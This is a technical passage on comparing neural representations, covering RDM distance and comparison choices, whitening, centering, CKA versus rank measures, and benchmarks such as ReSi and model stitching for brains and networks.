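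Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore used another criterion, that a classifier should often confuse two stimuli if they evoke similar activity. In 12 visual regions, they correlated each candidate measure with the accuracy of classifiers trained on each pair of stimuli. One data set came from 20 people who sorted 16 geometric shapes into categories, the other from 14 people who judged the sizes of objects in 54 natural images. The table gives z statistics for each measure's difference from Pearson correlation. Positive values mean a better match with the classifiers.

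| Measure | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 12.1 | −5.2 |
| Cosine | 4.5 | −22.8 |
| Mahalanobis, diagonal covariance | 8.8 | −7.6 |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | −3.2 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance with shrinkage | no significant difference | 11.3 |

Pearson correlation wasn't the best measure in either study, but the measures that did best in one study did worse than Pearson correlation in the other. The ranking of measures was almost the same in all 12 regions within each study, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but the correlation between the two studies was −0.27.

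It's hard to say why the results reversed. The studies differed in stimuli, task and amount of data, with six scanner runs for the shapes and sixteen for the natural images. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes more data, so the difference in runs might explain part of the reversal. The covariance was also computed across all stimulus classes rather than from residual noise, so these Mahalanobis distances aren't quite what Walther recommends. Z statistics measure the consistency of a difference rather than its size.

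Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also checked the ranking within the natural images by counting, for each measure, how often an object was closer to another of the same shape than to one of a different shape. Measures that had matched the classifier well on these images tended to do well on this check too (r = 0.63). But measures that had ranked high on the geometric shapes tended to do badly on it (r = −0.81), so a researcher who had used the geometric shapes to choose a measure would have chosen badly for the natural images.

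### What carries over to a noiseless network

A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same image, so measurement noise doesn't bias its distances upward. A cross-validated distance equals the ordinary one because the two halves of the data are identical. Every dissimilarity is perfectly reliable, so reliability is no basis for choosing between them.

Noise normalisation cannot be applied either, since Σ is zero. Schütt and colleagues justify it for noisy recordings by noting that distances measured after making the noise equal in all directions capture the information available to any linear readout. Without noise, a linear readout can separate any two distinct patterns perfectly, however close they are. Using Euclidean distance to measure discriminability in a network means assuming that later stages add equal, independent noise to every unit.

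It may seem natural to replace Σ with the covariance of the network's responses across stimuli. But this is the whitening step of CCA, and it runs into the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues. If a layer has at least n − 1 independent units, whitening turns its centered kernel matrix into C, the centering matrix. The squared distance between any two stimuli is then

```
C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij  =  2(1 − 1/n) + 2/n  =  2
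```

Every pair is equally far apart in every such layer. A true noise covariance prevents this because it adds information that the activations don't contain. With equal noise in every unit, Mahalanobis distance still separates the wide-layer examples G and H, which CCA scored as a perfect match.

Comparisons between a network and a brain combine both situations. Noise normalisation enlarges brain signals in directions where the recording has little noise, and in fMRI some of that noise comes from the scanner, breathing or head movement rather than from neurons. The network's RDM undergoes no matching change. A model could therefore fit better or worse for reasons unrelated to what the neurons represent, so it is worth computing the brain's RDM with and without the normalisation.

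The questions about overall activation and shared responses apply fully to neural networks. Rectified units give all patterns a common positive component, so correlation distances between images can be small even when the images evoke clearly different activity. Subtracting each unit's mean across images first can change the RDM considerably, and of two studies that report "correlation distance", one may have subtracted the mean and the other not.

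## Comparing dissimilarity matrices by rank, Pearson correlation or cosine

Two researchers who agree on every entry of both RDMs can still report opposite results if they compare the matrices in different ways. The representations A and B from the four-stimulus example have a linear CKA of 0, but the Pearson correlation of their RDMs is −0.5 and the uncentered cosine is 0.5.

### What each comparison ignores

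| Comparison | Calculation | Changes to one RDM that don't affect the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | Cosine of the two lists of entries | Multiplying all entries by a positive number |
| Pearson | Cosine after subtracting each list's mean | The same, plus adding a constant to all entries |
| Spearman | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Kendall's τ_a | (Pairs of entries in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | Any strictly increasing transformation |
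| Centered cosine | Cosine of the full matrices after removing row and column means | Multiplying all entries by a positive number |

With squared Euclidean distances, the centered cosine is linear CKA.

Diedrichsen and colleagues base the choice on what a model predicts. If it predicts only the order of the dissimilarities, they advise a rank correlation. If it also predicts their relative spacing, Pearson correlation is appropriate. The cosine further requires a dissimilarity of zero to mean that two stimuli evoke the same activity, which is always true in a noiseless network. Noise pushes ordinary distances above zero, so Diedrichsen and colleagues use Pearson correlation with ordinary distances and the cosine with cross-validated ones.

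The entries of the two RDMs, for the stimulus pairs (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,3), (2,4) and (3,4), are

```
D_A:   0  1  1  1  1  0
D_B:   1  0  1  1  0  1
```

Each list contains four ones, and two of these are in the same positions in both lists, so the cosine is 2/4. After subtracting the mean of 2/3 from each list, the sum of products is −2/3 and each sum of squares is 4/3, so the Pearson correlation is −0.5. Spearman's correlation is the same, because each list has only two distinct values and replacing them with ranks only shifts and rescales the list.

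Neither 0.5 nor −0.5 indicates a relation between A and B. The cosine is positive because dissimilarities can't be negative. Pearson correlation is negative because, with only four stimuli, two pictures that are together in A are always apart in B. If n stimuli are spread equally over the four combinations of category and style, Pearson correlation is −1/(n − 2), or −0.03 for 40 stimuli. The cosine remains 0.5 and CKA remains 0 regardless of n.

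Halving every entry of D_A and adding 0.5 raises dissimilarities within a group from 0 to 0.5 and leaves those between groups at 1. Pearson and Spearman correlations between the old and new RDMs are 1, but the cosine is 0.94 and CKA is 0.90. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated a choice between two models that differed only in the ratio of within-group to between-group dissimilarity. Choosing by Pearson correlation gave the right model half the time, no better than chance, while the cosine could distinguish the two models.

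### Order or magnitude

The dissimilarities 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.91. If the last value in the second sequence keeps growing, the Pearson correlation falls towards 0.65 while the Spearman correlation stays at 1.

Ranks are the safer choice if all we know about a measured dissimilarity is that it rises with the true one. This is common with human judgments. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) uses only the direction of each comparison, for example that an alligator is more like a panda than like toothpaste. It doesn't assume any particular relation between how often people choose an answer and how large the perceived difference is.

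Ranks also discard information, and they can turn tiny differences into large ones. Take these two sets of squared distances:

```
1.00   1.01   1.02   1.03   1.04   2.50
1.04   1.03   1.02   1.01   1.00   2.50
```

The two sets of distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.999 but a Spearman correlation of −0.14. Five of the distances are nearly equal, so an error of a few per cent can reverse their order. Diedrichsen and colleagues also note that rank correlations can have less statistical power than comparisons of magnitude.

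Schütt and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio that makes this power measurable:

```
variance between the models' average scores
-------------------------------------------------------------
average variance of a model's score over repeated experiments
```

A high score is therefore no advantage in itself. A comparison discriminates better between models if it separates their average scores without making each score less stable. Schütt and colleagues simulated brain scans from single layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and tried to identify the layer used. At the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons, another layer significantly outperformed the true one in 1.5% of cases.

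Another of their simulations compared two models that fitted equally well over 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a small sample of those stimuli. Statistical tests that allowed for variation between people but not between stimuli wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of experiments. Researchers who want to generalise beyond their stimuli need to allow for variation between stimuli, whichever comparison they use.

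### When a model predicts ties

A category model often predicts the same dissimilarity for many pairs of stimuli, and Spearman's correlation can be higher for such a model than for a more informative one. Suppose the measured dissimilarities have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4. A detailed model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and a two-level model predicts 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Both models separate the three small dissimilarities from the three large ones. Within those two groups there are six comparisons, all of which the two-level model predicts as ties. The detailed model gets four of them right, but its Spearman correlation is lower.

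| Comparison | Detailed model | Two-level model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Expected Spearman (ρ_a) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ_b | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ_a | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Spearman's correlation gives tied entries their average rank and then divides by the spread of the ranks, which ties reduce. Kendall's τ_b makes a similar adjustment. Both therefore give the two-level model a higher score for tying entries that are difficult to rank.

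Kendall's τ_a counts a tie as neither right nor wrong but keeps it in the denominator. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend it if any model predicts ties. Schütt and colleagues introduced ρ_a as a faster alternative. It is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties, so predicting a tie scores no higher on average than ordering the tied values at random.

An RDM with ties has a τ_a below 1 even when compared with itself. For D_A, it is 8/15, or 0.53. This is harmless when ranking several models against the same data, but it makes τ_a awkward as a similarity score for two networks. However, exact ties are rare in real activations.

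### Whitening the errors

If all stimuli have equal, independent noise, the errors in the pattern differences x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the noise of stimulus 1. If the noise is also Gaussian and there are no true differences, the squared distances have a correlation of 0.5², or 0.25. Ordinary Pearson correlation and cosine treat these distances as independent.

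A *whitened* comparison corrects for this. Let d and m be the lists of measured and predicted dissimilarities, and let V be the covariance matrix of the errors in d:

```
whitened cosine  =  dᵀV⁻¹m / √( dᵀV⁻¹d · mᵀV⁻¹m )
```

Subtracting the mean from both lists first gives a whitened Pearson correlation. Diedrichsen and colleagues simplify V by calculating it as if all true distances were zero. They recommend the whitened cosine with cross-validated distances.

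Whitening matters more with more stimuli. For n stimuli, the overall level of the dissimilarities has n times the error variance of most other patterns in the RDM. Patterns in which some stimuli move away from all the others have n/2 times the error variance of most patterns. With 40 stimuli, an unwhitened comparison gives the overall level the same weight as patterns with one-fortieth of its error variance.

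Diedrichsen and colleagues tested cross-validation and whitening separately. In their simulation with noise shared between neighbouring conditions, Pearson correlation on ordinary distances distinguished correctly between the groupings of D_A and D_B in 65.1% of cases, no matter how they divided the data. The cosine on cross-validated distances was less accurate when they split the data into two parts, but more accurate with more than two. With independent noise, Pearson correlation was always more accurate.

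Their earlier work had found that ignoring the correlations led to 3–12% fewer correct choices than a likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible method when its assumptions hold. They then simulated three fMRI designs, one with 5 finger movements, one with 31, and one with photographs of objects. Whitening substantially improved both Pearson correlation and the cosine, often bringing them close to the likelihood-ratio test. The advantage grew when they relabelled the same simulated data to have 40 conditions instead of 5.

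They conclude that whitening never does worse and see no reason to use the standard versions. The simulations support this for noisy recordings, including some with moderately non-Gaussian noise. Two noiseless networks have no measurement errors to whiten, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

### For and against centering

Centering still changes the comparison of noiseless networks. Linear CKA is the whitened cosine of ordinary squared distances, assuming equal, independent noise. It gives less weight to the same patterns in the RDM even without noise. Unlike Pearson correlation, linear CKA doesn't completely remove the overall level of the dissimilarities.

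Williams makes the case for centering with three stimuli, where the uncentered cosine of squared distances can't fall below 1/3. Geometry explains this limit. Let p, q and r be the squared distances between three points. By Heron's formula for the area of a triangle,

```
2(pq + qr + rp) − (p² + q² + r²)  =  16 · area²  ≥  0

so    (p + q + r)²  ≥  2(p² + q² + r²)
```

The second line means that the vector (p, q, r) makes an angle of at most 35.3° with (1, 1, 1), so every possible RDM for three stimuli lies inside a cone around that direction. Two RDMs on opposite sides of the cone are 70.5° apart, which gives a cosine of 1/3.

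The limit falls as the number of stimuli grows. If a different single stimulus stands apart in each representation, the uncentered cosine is 1/(n − 1). But A and B still have a cosine of 0.5 in a balanced design of any size, so no single value of the uncentered cosine means that two representations are unrelated.

Centering makes 0 mean that no unit in one network covaries with any unit in the other. It doesn't make 0 the average score for unrelated data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average linear CKA after randomly reassigning one network's patterns to the stimuli:

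```
average CKA  =  √( PR_X · PR_Y ) / (n − 1)
```

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of dimensions. If PR is 100 in both networks, the average is 0.1 with 1,001 stimuli and 0.5 with 201.

For two copies of A, a third of the reassignments give a CKA of 1 and the rest give 0, for an average of 1/3. The corresponding Pearson correlations are 1 and −0.5, for an average of 0, which is the right value for a random pairing. However, Pearson correlation gives −0.5 for two particular networks with no covariance, where CKA correctly gives 0. Like Pearson correlation, debiased CKA averages 0 under random pairing.

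CKA-like scores are also high for most models. Diedrichsen and colleagues point out that the whitened cosine is positive if the model and the data both separate at least one of the same pairs of stimuli, and that it is often close to 1. They suggest comparing every model with a null model in which all stimuli are equally far apart. With ordinary distances, this null model scores 0.58 against A.

For two noiseless networks, I prefer the centered cosine, reported with the random-pairing average. The uncentered cosine has neither a fixed zero nor a fixed average.

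### Distances in the same order with a low CKA

Two networks can agree on the order of all their distances and still have a CKA close to zero. Shi and colleagues prove this by starting with activation patterns of length one, no two of them identical, and their kernel matrix K. They then transform every entry:

```
K′_ij = exp( β(K_ij − 1) ),     β > 0
```

This is an RBF kernel with bandwidth 1/√β. The exponential is increasing, so all the distances keep their order. Spearman's correlation is 1, and each stimulus has the same nearest neighbours as before. But as β grows and the bandwidth shrinks, K′ approaches the identity matrix, and

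```
linear CKA  →  √( PR / (n − 1) )
```

where PR is the participation ratio of the original representation. If it is 10 and there are 1,001 stimuli, CKA falls to 0.1.

In this extreme case, the low CKA seems more informative than the perfect rank correlation. With β = 20, two pairs of stimuli whose original cosine similarities are 0.5 and 0.6 have squared distances of 1.9999 and 1.9993, so a tiny amount of noise could reverse their order.

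A second result covers less extreme cases. Suppose the distances in Y are an increasing function φ of those in X, called a *monotone link*, plus independent random deviations. With many stimuli,

```
CKA(D_X, D_Y)  ≈  CKA(D_X, φ(D_X)) / √(1 + v_R/v_φ)
```

Here v_R is the variance of the deviations and v_φ is the mean squared size of the centered φ(D_X). If the link alone reduces CKA to 0.9 and v_R is a quarter of v_φ, the deviations reduce it further, to about 0.80. Rank measures are unaffected by the link but still change with the deviations.

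Training can produce such links. Shi and colleagues study two contrastive objectives that train a network to give related inputs similar representations. In a simplified model with unlimited data, the two objectives lead to the same order of distances but a CKA below 1. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners had the same full order of distances after 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), but 94 did after 2³⁴ (about 17 billion). Several predictions failed in trained image networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

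Shi and colleagues compared pretrained vision and language models in 136 pairs, fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. In the median pair, allowing any increasing function instead of a straight line with an offset explained only a further 0.04% of the discrepancy at one depth and 0.12% at another. Pearson correlation already allows for a straight line with an offset, so switching to ranks would have corrected almost nothing in this comparison.

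You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, add agreement in magnitude gradually. They start with measures of which stimuli are neighbours, or which links belong to the shortest network connecting all stimuli. They then give each shared link the weight

```
exp( −|log(d_X/d_Y)| / τ )
```

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths after rescaling. As they reduced τ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, alignment between vision and language models weakened, and its increase with model capability flattened. But τ = 0.01 is already strict. A 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 10% difference reduces it to less than 0.0001. The result rules out very close agreement in magnitude but is compatible with approximate agreement.

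### Triplets and quadruplets

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose two rank measures that read as percentages:

- The *Triplet Similarity Index* (TSI) asks whether stimulus i is closer to j than to k. It is the share of such comparisons with the same answer in both networks.
- The *Quadruplet Similarity Index* (QSI) asks whether i and j are closer together than k and l, with four different stimuli.

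Without ties, QSI and TSI are both closely related to Kendall's τ_a. If a fraction p of all comparisons between distances agree, then τ_a = 2p − 1. Comparisons that share a stimulus make up only 4/(n + 1) of the total, or 4% for 100 stimuli, so τ_a on a large RDM is almost 2·QSI − 1. TSI differs more from τ_a because it uses only the order of distances from each stimulus. Without ties, it equals 1 exactly when every stimulus has the same k nearest neighbours in both RDMs, for every k.

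An example by Soares and colleagues shows how TSI and QSI can differ. Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and the last one moves to D + 1. Each point's distances to the others stay in the same order, so TSI is 1. But the distances within the two close pairs, which were 1 and 2, are now both 1. Two of the three quadruplet comparisons change, including the one between these distances, so QSI is 1/3.

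For independent representations without ties, both indices average 1/2 regardless of the number of stimuli or dimensions. This stable baseline isn't unique to the new indices, since it corresponds to a τ_a of 0. In simulations with independent random data, CKA covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The random-pairing formula predicts this because its value approaches 1 as the participation ratio approaches n − 1.

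Ties can make the indices misleading. A comparison counts as agreement if both networks have a tie, and as disagreement if only one does. For A and B, TSI is 0, but QSI is 1 because all three quadruplet comparisons are ties in both representations. Neither index is suitable for simple category models.

Their main advantage is a limit on how much outliers can change the score. If a fraction f of a large set of stimuli moves arbitrarily, TSI changes by at most about 1 − (1 − f)³, or 0.06 for f = 0.02. Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points in an artificial data set and 2% of the image representations in a vision transformer. As the shift grew, CKA fell almost to 0, while TSI stayed at about 0.94 in the artificial data. The limit is weak when many stimuli move, since moving half of them could change TSI by up to 0.875. Limiting the effect of outliers also has the same drawback as removing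 them.

TSI and QSI also give small distances full weight. If two clusters lie far apart and the points within one of them trade places, CKA approaches 1 as the gap between the clusters grows, but TSI and QSI both detect the change. The dissimilarities 1 − TSI and 1 − QSI obey the triangle inequality, unlike the usual Spearman dissimilarity.

Estimating the indices from random comparisons takes little compute. About 18,400 triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, even for 50,000 images, which have about 6 × 10¹³ triplets. This margin includes the error from sampling triplets but not from sampling images.

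Soares and colleagues also compared image and label representations in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Both indices rose with model size and accuracy, but CKA fell between the medium and large models. They count this against CKA because they expect more accurate models to be better aligned. The result is suggestive at best, because they tested only three models and the layer width also changed from 512 to 768 between the medium and large ones. One of the scores they report, 0.57, means that 57% of the comparisons agree, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. It corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.14.

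## Which measures track what the networks do

Soares and colleagues criticized CKA because its score fell from one CLIP model to another while accuracy rose. They were assuming that a good measure tracks what networks do. If that is right, researchers might also use networks' behaviour to decide which transformations a measure should ignore.

### CKA and CCA as agreement between linear decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect the two in theory. They give each network the best linear readout for the same task and ask how well the two readouts agree. A task is a list z of n target values, one per stimulus. For centered activations X, the readout weights w maximise

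```
(1/n) z·Xw − ½ wᵀGw ,     G = κ₁ XᵀX/n + κ₂ I
```

The first term rewards outputs that match the targets. The second is a cost, in which κ₁ penalises the activity of the readout and κ₂ penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights and the output they produce:

```
w = G⁻¹Xᵀz / n          Xw = S_X z ,     S_X = X G⁻¹ Xᵀ / n
```

The other network's output is S_Y z, so the agreement on this task is the dot product zᵀS_X S_Y z. Averaging over tasks with E[zzᵀ] = I turns this into tr(S_X S_Y). Dividing by each network's average agreement with itself gives

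```
tr(S_X S_Y) / ( ‖S_X‖ · ‖S_Y‖ )  =  linear CKA          if κ₁ = 0 and κ₂ > 0
                                 =  mean squared CCA    if κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0
```

The CCA result applies to layers of equal width. Setting κ₁ = 1 with a positive κ₂ gives ridge regression, which lies between the two.

Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore means choosing whether a readout can use large weights without penalty. Suppose the task is to tell photographs from drawings, using AB or [a 0.1b] from the four-stimulus example. CCA's readout can use large weights, so it gives the same output from both. CKA's readout weights each unit by its covariance with the target, so its output from [a 0.1b] is 1% as strong as its output from AB.

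The condition E[zzᵀ] = I means that the targets of different stimuli are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Labelling every picture by a separate coin flip satisfies it. Two nearly identical photographs of one dog are then as likely to get opposite labels as the same label, unlike in most tasks networks are trained on. Harvey and colleagues also derive the average agreement for other task distributions, which is tr(S_X K_z S_Y) with K_z = E[zzᵀ]. A and AB have a CKA of 0.71, but the score rises to 0.95 if 90% of tasks are telling dogs from cars and 10% are telling photographs from drawings.

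Procrustes distance has a looser link to decoding. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the two representations after multiplying each by its own G^(−1/2)/√n, and let D² be the average squared difference between the two readouts' outputs. If S_X and S_Y both have trace one, then

```
P⁴/R  ≤  D²  ≤  (4P² − P⁴)/R ,     R = (Σ|λ_i|)² / Σλ_i²
```

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of S_X − S_Y. R is the effective number of dimensions in which the two matrices differ, and it is at least 2 here.

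A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts agree on average. The reverse guarantee, that readouts which agree on average imply a small Procrustes distance, weakens as R grows. If D² is 0.01, P² lies between 0.005 and 0.14 for R = 2, but between 0.27 and 1 for R = 100, where the maximum possible P² is 2. The ranges differ partly because D² can't exceed 4/R, so 0.01 is 0.5% of its maximum for R = 2 and 25% for R = 100.

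These results concern linear readouts and averages over many tasks. A trained network has one nonlinear readout, so whether the measures track its behaviour has to be tested empirically.

### Sensitivity and specificity in 2021

Ding and colleagues set up the first systematic test. They wanted a measure to be *sensitive* to changes that affect behaviour and *specific*, meaning that it should not respond to changes that don't. Their procedure was as follows:

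1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as random seed or layer depth.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record the difference in accuracy from the reference and the dissimilarity to it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

For the first two kinds of variation, the accuracy was that of a linear classifier trained on the layer, called a *probe*. For the rest, it was the whole model's accuracy on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data. The table shows Spearman correlations.

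| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed and depth, BERT | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and depth, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Unfamiliar sentence patterns | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
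| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | House-number probe | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The image layers had more units than there were images, so projection-weighted CCA couldn't be computed for them.

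CKA ranked first when depth varied, and projection-weighted CCA ranked first when components were deleted or only the fine-tuning seed changed. Procrustes was rarely first but never far behind, and it had the highest average for language, 0.58 against 0.56 and 0.54 for the other two measures. These differences are small and depend on how many tests of each kind the benchmark contains.

The fine-tuning result is the most surprising because distances between activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The distances barely predicted accuracy in the antonym, number and corruption tests. Ding and colleagues offered these tests as a challenge for later measures, and they suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in them for any measure to track it.

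### The ReSi benchmark

Three measures and two families of network are a narrow basis for a general recommendation. *RESI* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its benchmark, ReSi, has six tests.

Two of the benchmark's tests use predictions. For each dataset, they compare ten models that differ only in their seed. One test correlates the models' representational similarity with how close their accuracies are, and the other with how closely their outputs agree on individual inputs. The main output comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are.

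Three more tests use groups of five models that Klabunde and colleagues trained differently on purpose:

- on correct labels, or on labels of which some or all were random;
- with an artificial clue in the input that gave away the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance;
- with different amounts of *augmentation*, which means altering the training inputs in ways that leave the label unchanged.

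A measure does well if pairs from the same group get higher similarities than pairs from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. An uninformative measure would score about 0.44 with two groups of five and 0.17 with five groups of five. The sixth test checks whether layers of one network become less similar as they get farther apart in the network.

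The next table gives results for BERT on film-review sentences, then for ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. One-to-one matching is the average correlation between paired units. For each stimulus, Jaccard similarity is the number of nearest neighbours the two networks share, divided by the number that appear in either network's list.

| Test | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | One-to-one matching | Jaccard |
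| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy difference | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.01 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
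| Augmentation | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Higher is better throughout. A negative number in the first two rows means that models with more similar representations behaved less alike.

Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision and, like other neighbour-based measures, did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out, and measures based on CCA generally did worse than those based on alignment, similarity matrices or neighbours.

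No invariance class consistently performs best. Measures that ignore every invertible linear map have the weakest record of the three main options, but even projection-weighted CCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly. Invariance also explains only part of the pattern, since CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all ignore rotations and overall scale but give quite different results.

Whether a measure ignores overall scale can matter more than the choice between these formulas. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, and only one removes each representation's scale. Keeping the scale raised the score for detecting random labels in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86. In a graph network, it lowered the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18.

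Single entries should be interpreted with caution. Ten models make 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The groups in the design-based tests also depend on an assumption about what training does. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour can still work differently inside. ATest can also be passed by a statistic as crude as how closely a network's activation patterns point in their average direction. Comparing networks on that single number scored 0.96 for random labels in BERT, where CKA scored 0.59.

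### Combining layers

All the ReSi tests except the sixth use only the last hidden layer. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several layers before comparing networks. They rescale each layer's centered kernel matrix and add 1/n to every entry, so that no entry is negative and each row sums to one. Each row then gives the probabilities of jumping from one stimulus to the others. Rescaling and shifting the matrix this way leaves CKA unchanged. They then multiply the matrices of several layers together and compute CKA on the products.

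Their results include the ReSi scores of the older measures on more networks. The table shows the correlation with accuracy differences.

| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | VGG11 | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.33 | – | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
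| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| One-to-one matching | −0.33 | 0.53 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| CKA on combined layers | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

CKA's correlation ranges from 0.36 to −0.20 across four image classifiers trained on the same pictures. Testing only VGG19 instead of only ResNet18 would have changed the recommendation from using CKA to avoiding it.

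Combining layers helped most in the language models. It also raised the correlations on two of Ding and colleagues' challenge tests, from 0.23 with ordinary CKA to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. The combined version ignores the same transformations of each layer as ordinary CKA, so these gains came from using more of the network rather than from a different invariance class.

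However, the best layers to combine depended on the behaviour. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for agreement on individual outputs. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which layers to use may not get the same gains. Khandait and Gerken report mixed results on graphs.

### Telling model families apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, obtained a much clearer ranking with a different criterion. They took 35 vision models, all pretrained on the same ImageNet collection, and grouped them into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. A good measure should give higher similarities within a family than between families. They measured the separation by

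```
d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √( average of the two variances )
```

| Measure | d′ |
| --- | --- |
| RSA (correlation distance, Pearson comparison) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map between networks, separation fell as the map became more flexible, from matching units to rotation to regression. The pattern was similar for other image collections, and for brain scans when the task was to tell visual regions apart across people. But CKA and Procrustes are invariant to the same transformations and still differ by almost a point in separation, so flexibility doesn't fully explain the differences between measures.

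This is good evidence that geometry and unit tuning reflect how a network was built, but weaker evidence about what the network does. Two families may classify images in much the same way, in which case a high similarity score is arguably right. Wu and colleagues leave open whether regression and CCA separate the families poorly because the families really converge or because the measures are limited.

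They also combined the measures by turning each table of similarities into a graph and repeatedly updating each graph using the others, which strengthens links that several measures support. The fused table reached a d′ of 12.42, far above the score from simple averaging. Some of that increase is expected, because reinforcing shared neighbourhoods also makes clusters tighter. In the fused table, models trained without labels mostly grouped together, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

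### Stitching two networks together

*Model stitching* tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. Cut two trained networks at some layer, keep the front of the first and the back of the second, and join them with a simple learned map:

```
stitched(x) = back₂( map( front₁(x) ) )
```

Both networks stay frozen while the map is trained. If the stitched network is accurate, the first network's layer contains the information that the second network's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can extract.

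In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched together convolutional networks with the same architecture but different seeds. They fitted the map between them in two ways. *Direct matching* uses least squares to bring the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's. *Task-loss matching* trains the map so that the stitched network reproduces the second network's outputs, regardless of how close the activations are.

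Task-loss matching came close to the original accuracy at almost every layer of a ResNet-20. Its worst result, after the first convolution, was 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did well at some layers, but its accuracy collapsed at others. As task-loss training improved the stitched network, the CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations tended to fall.

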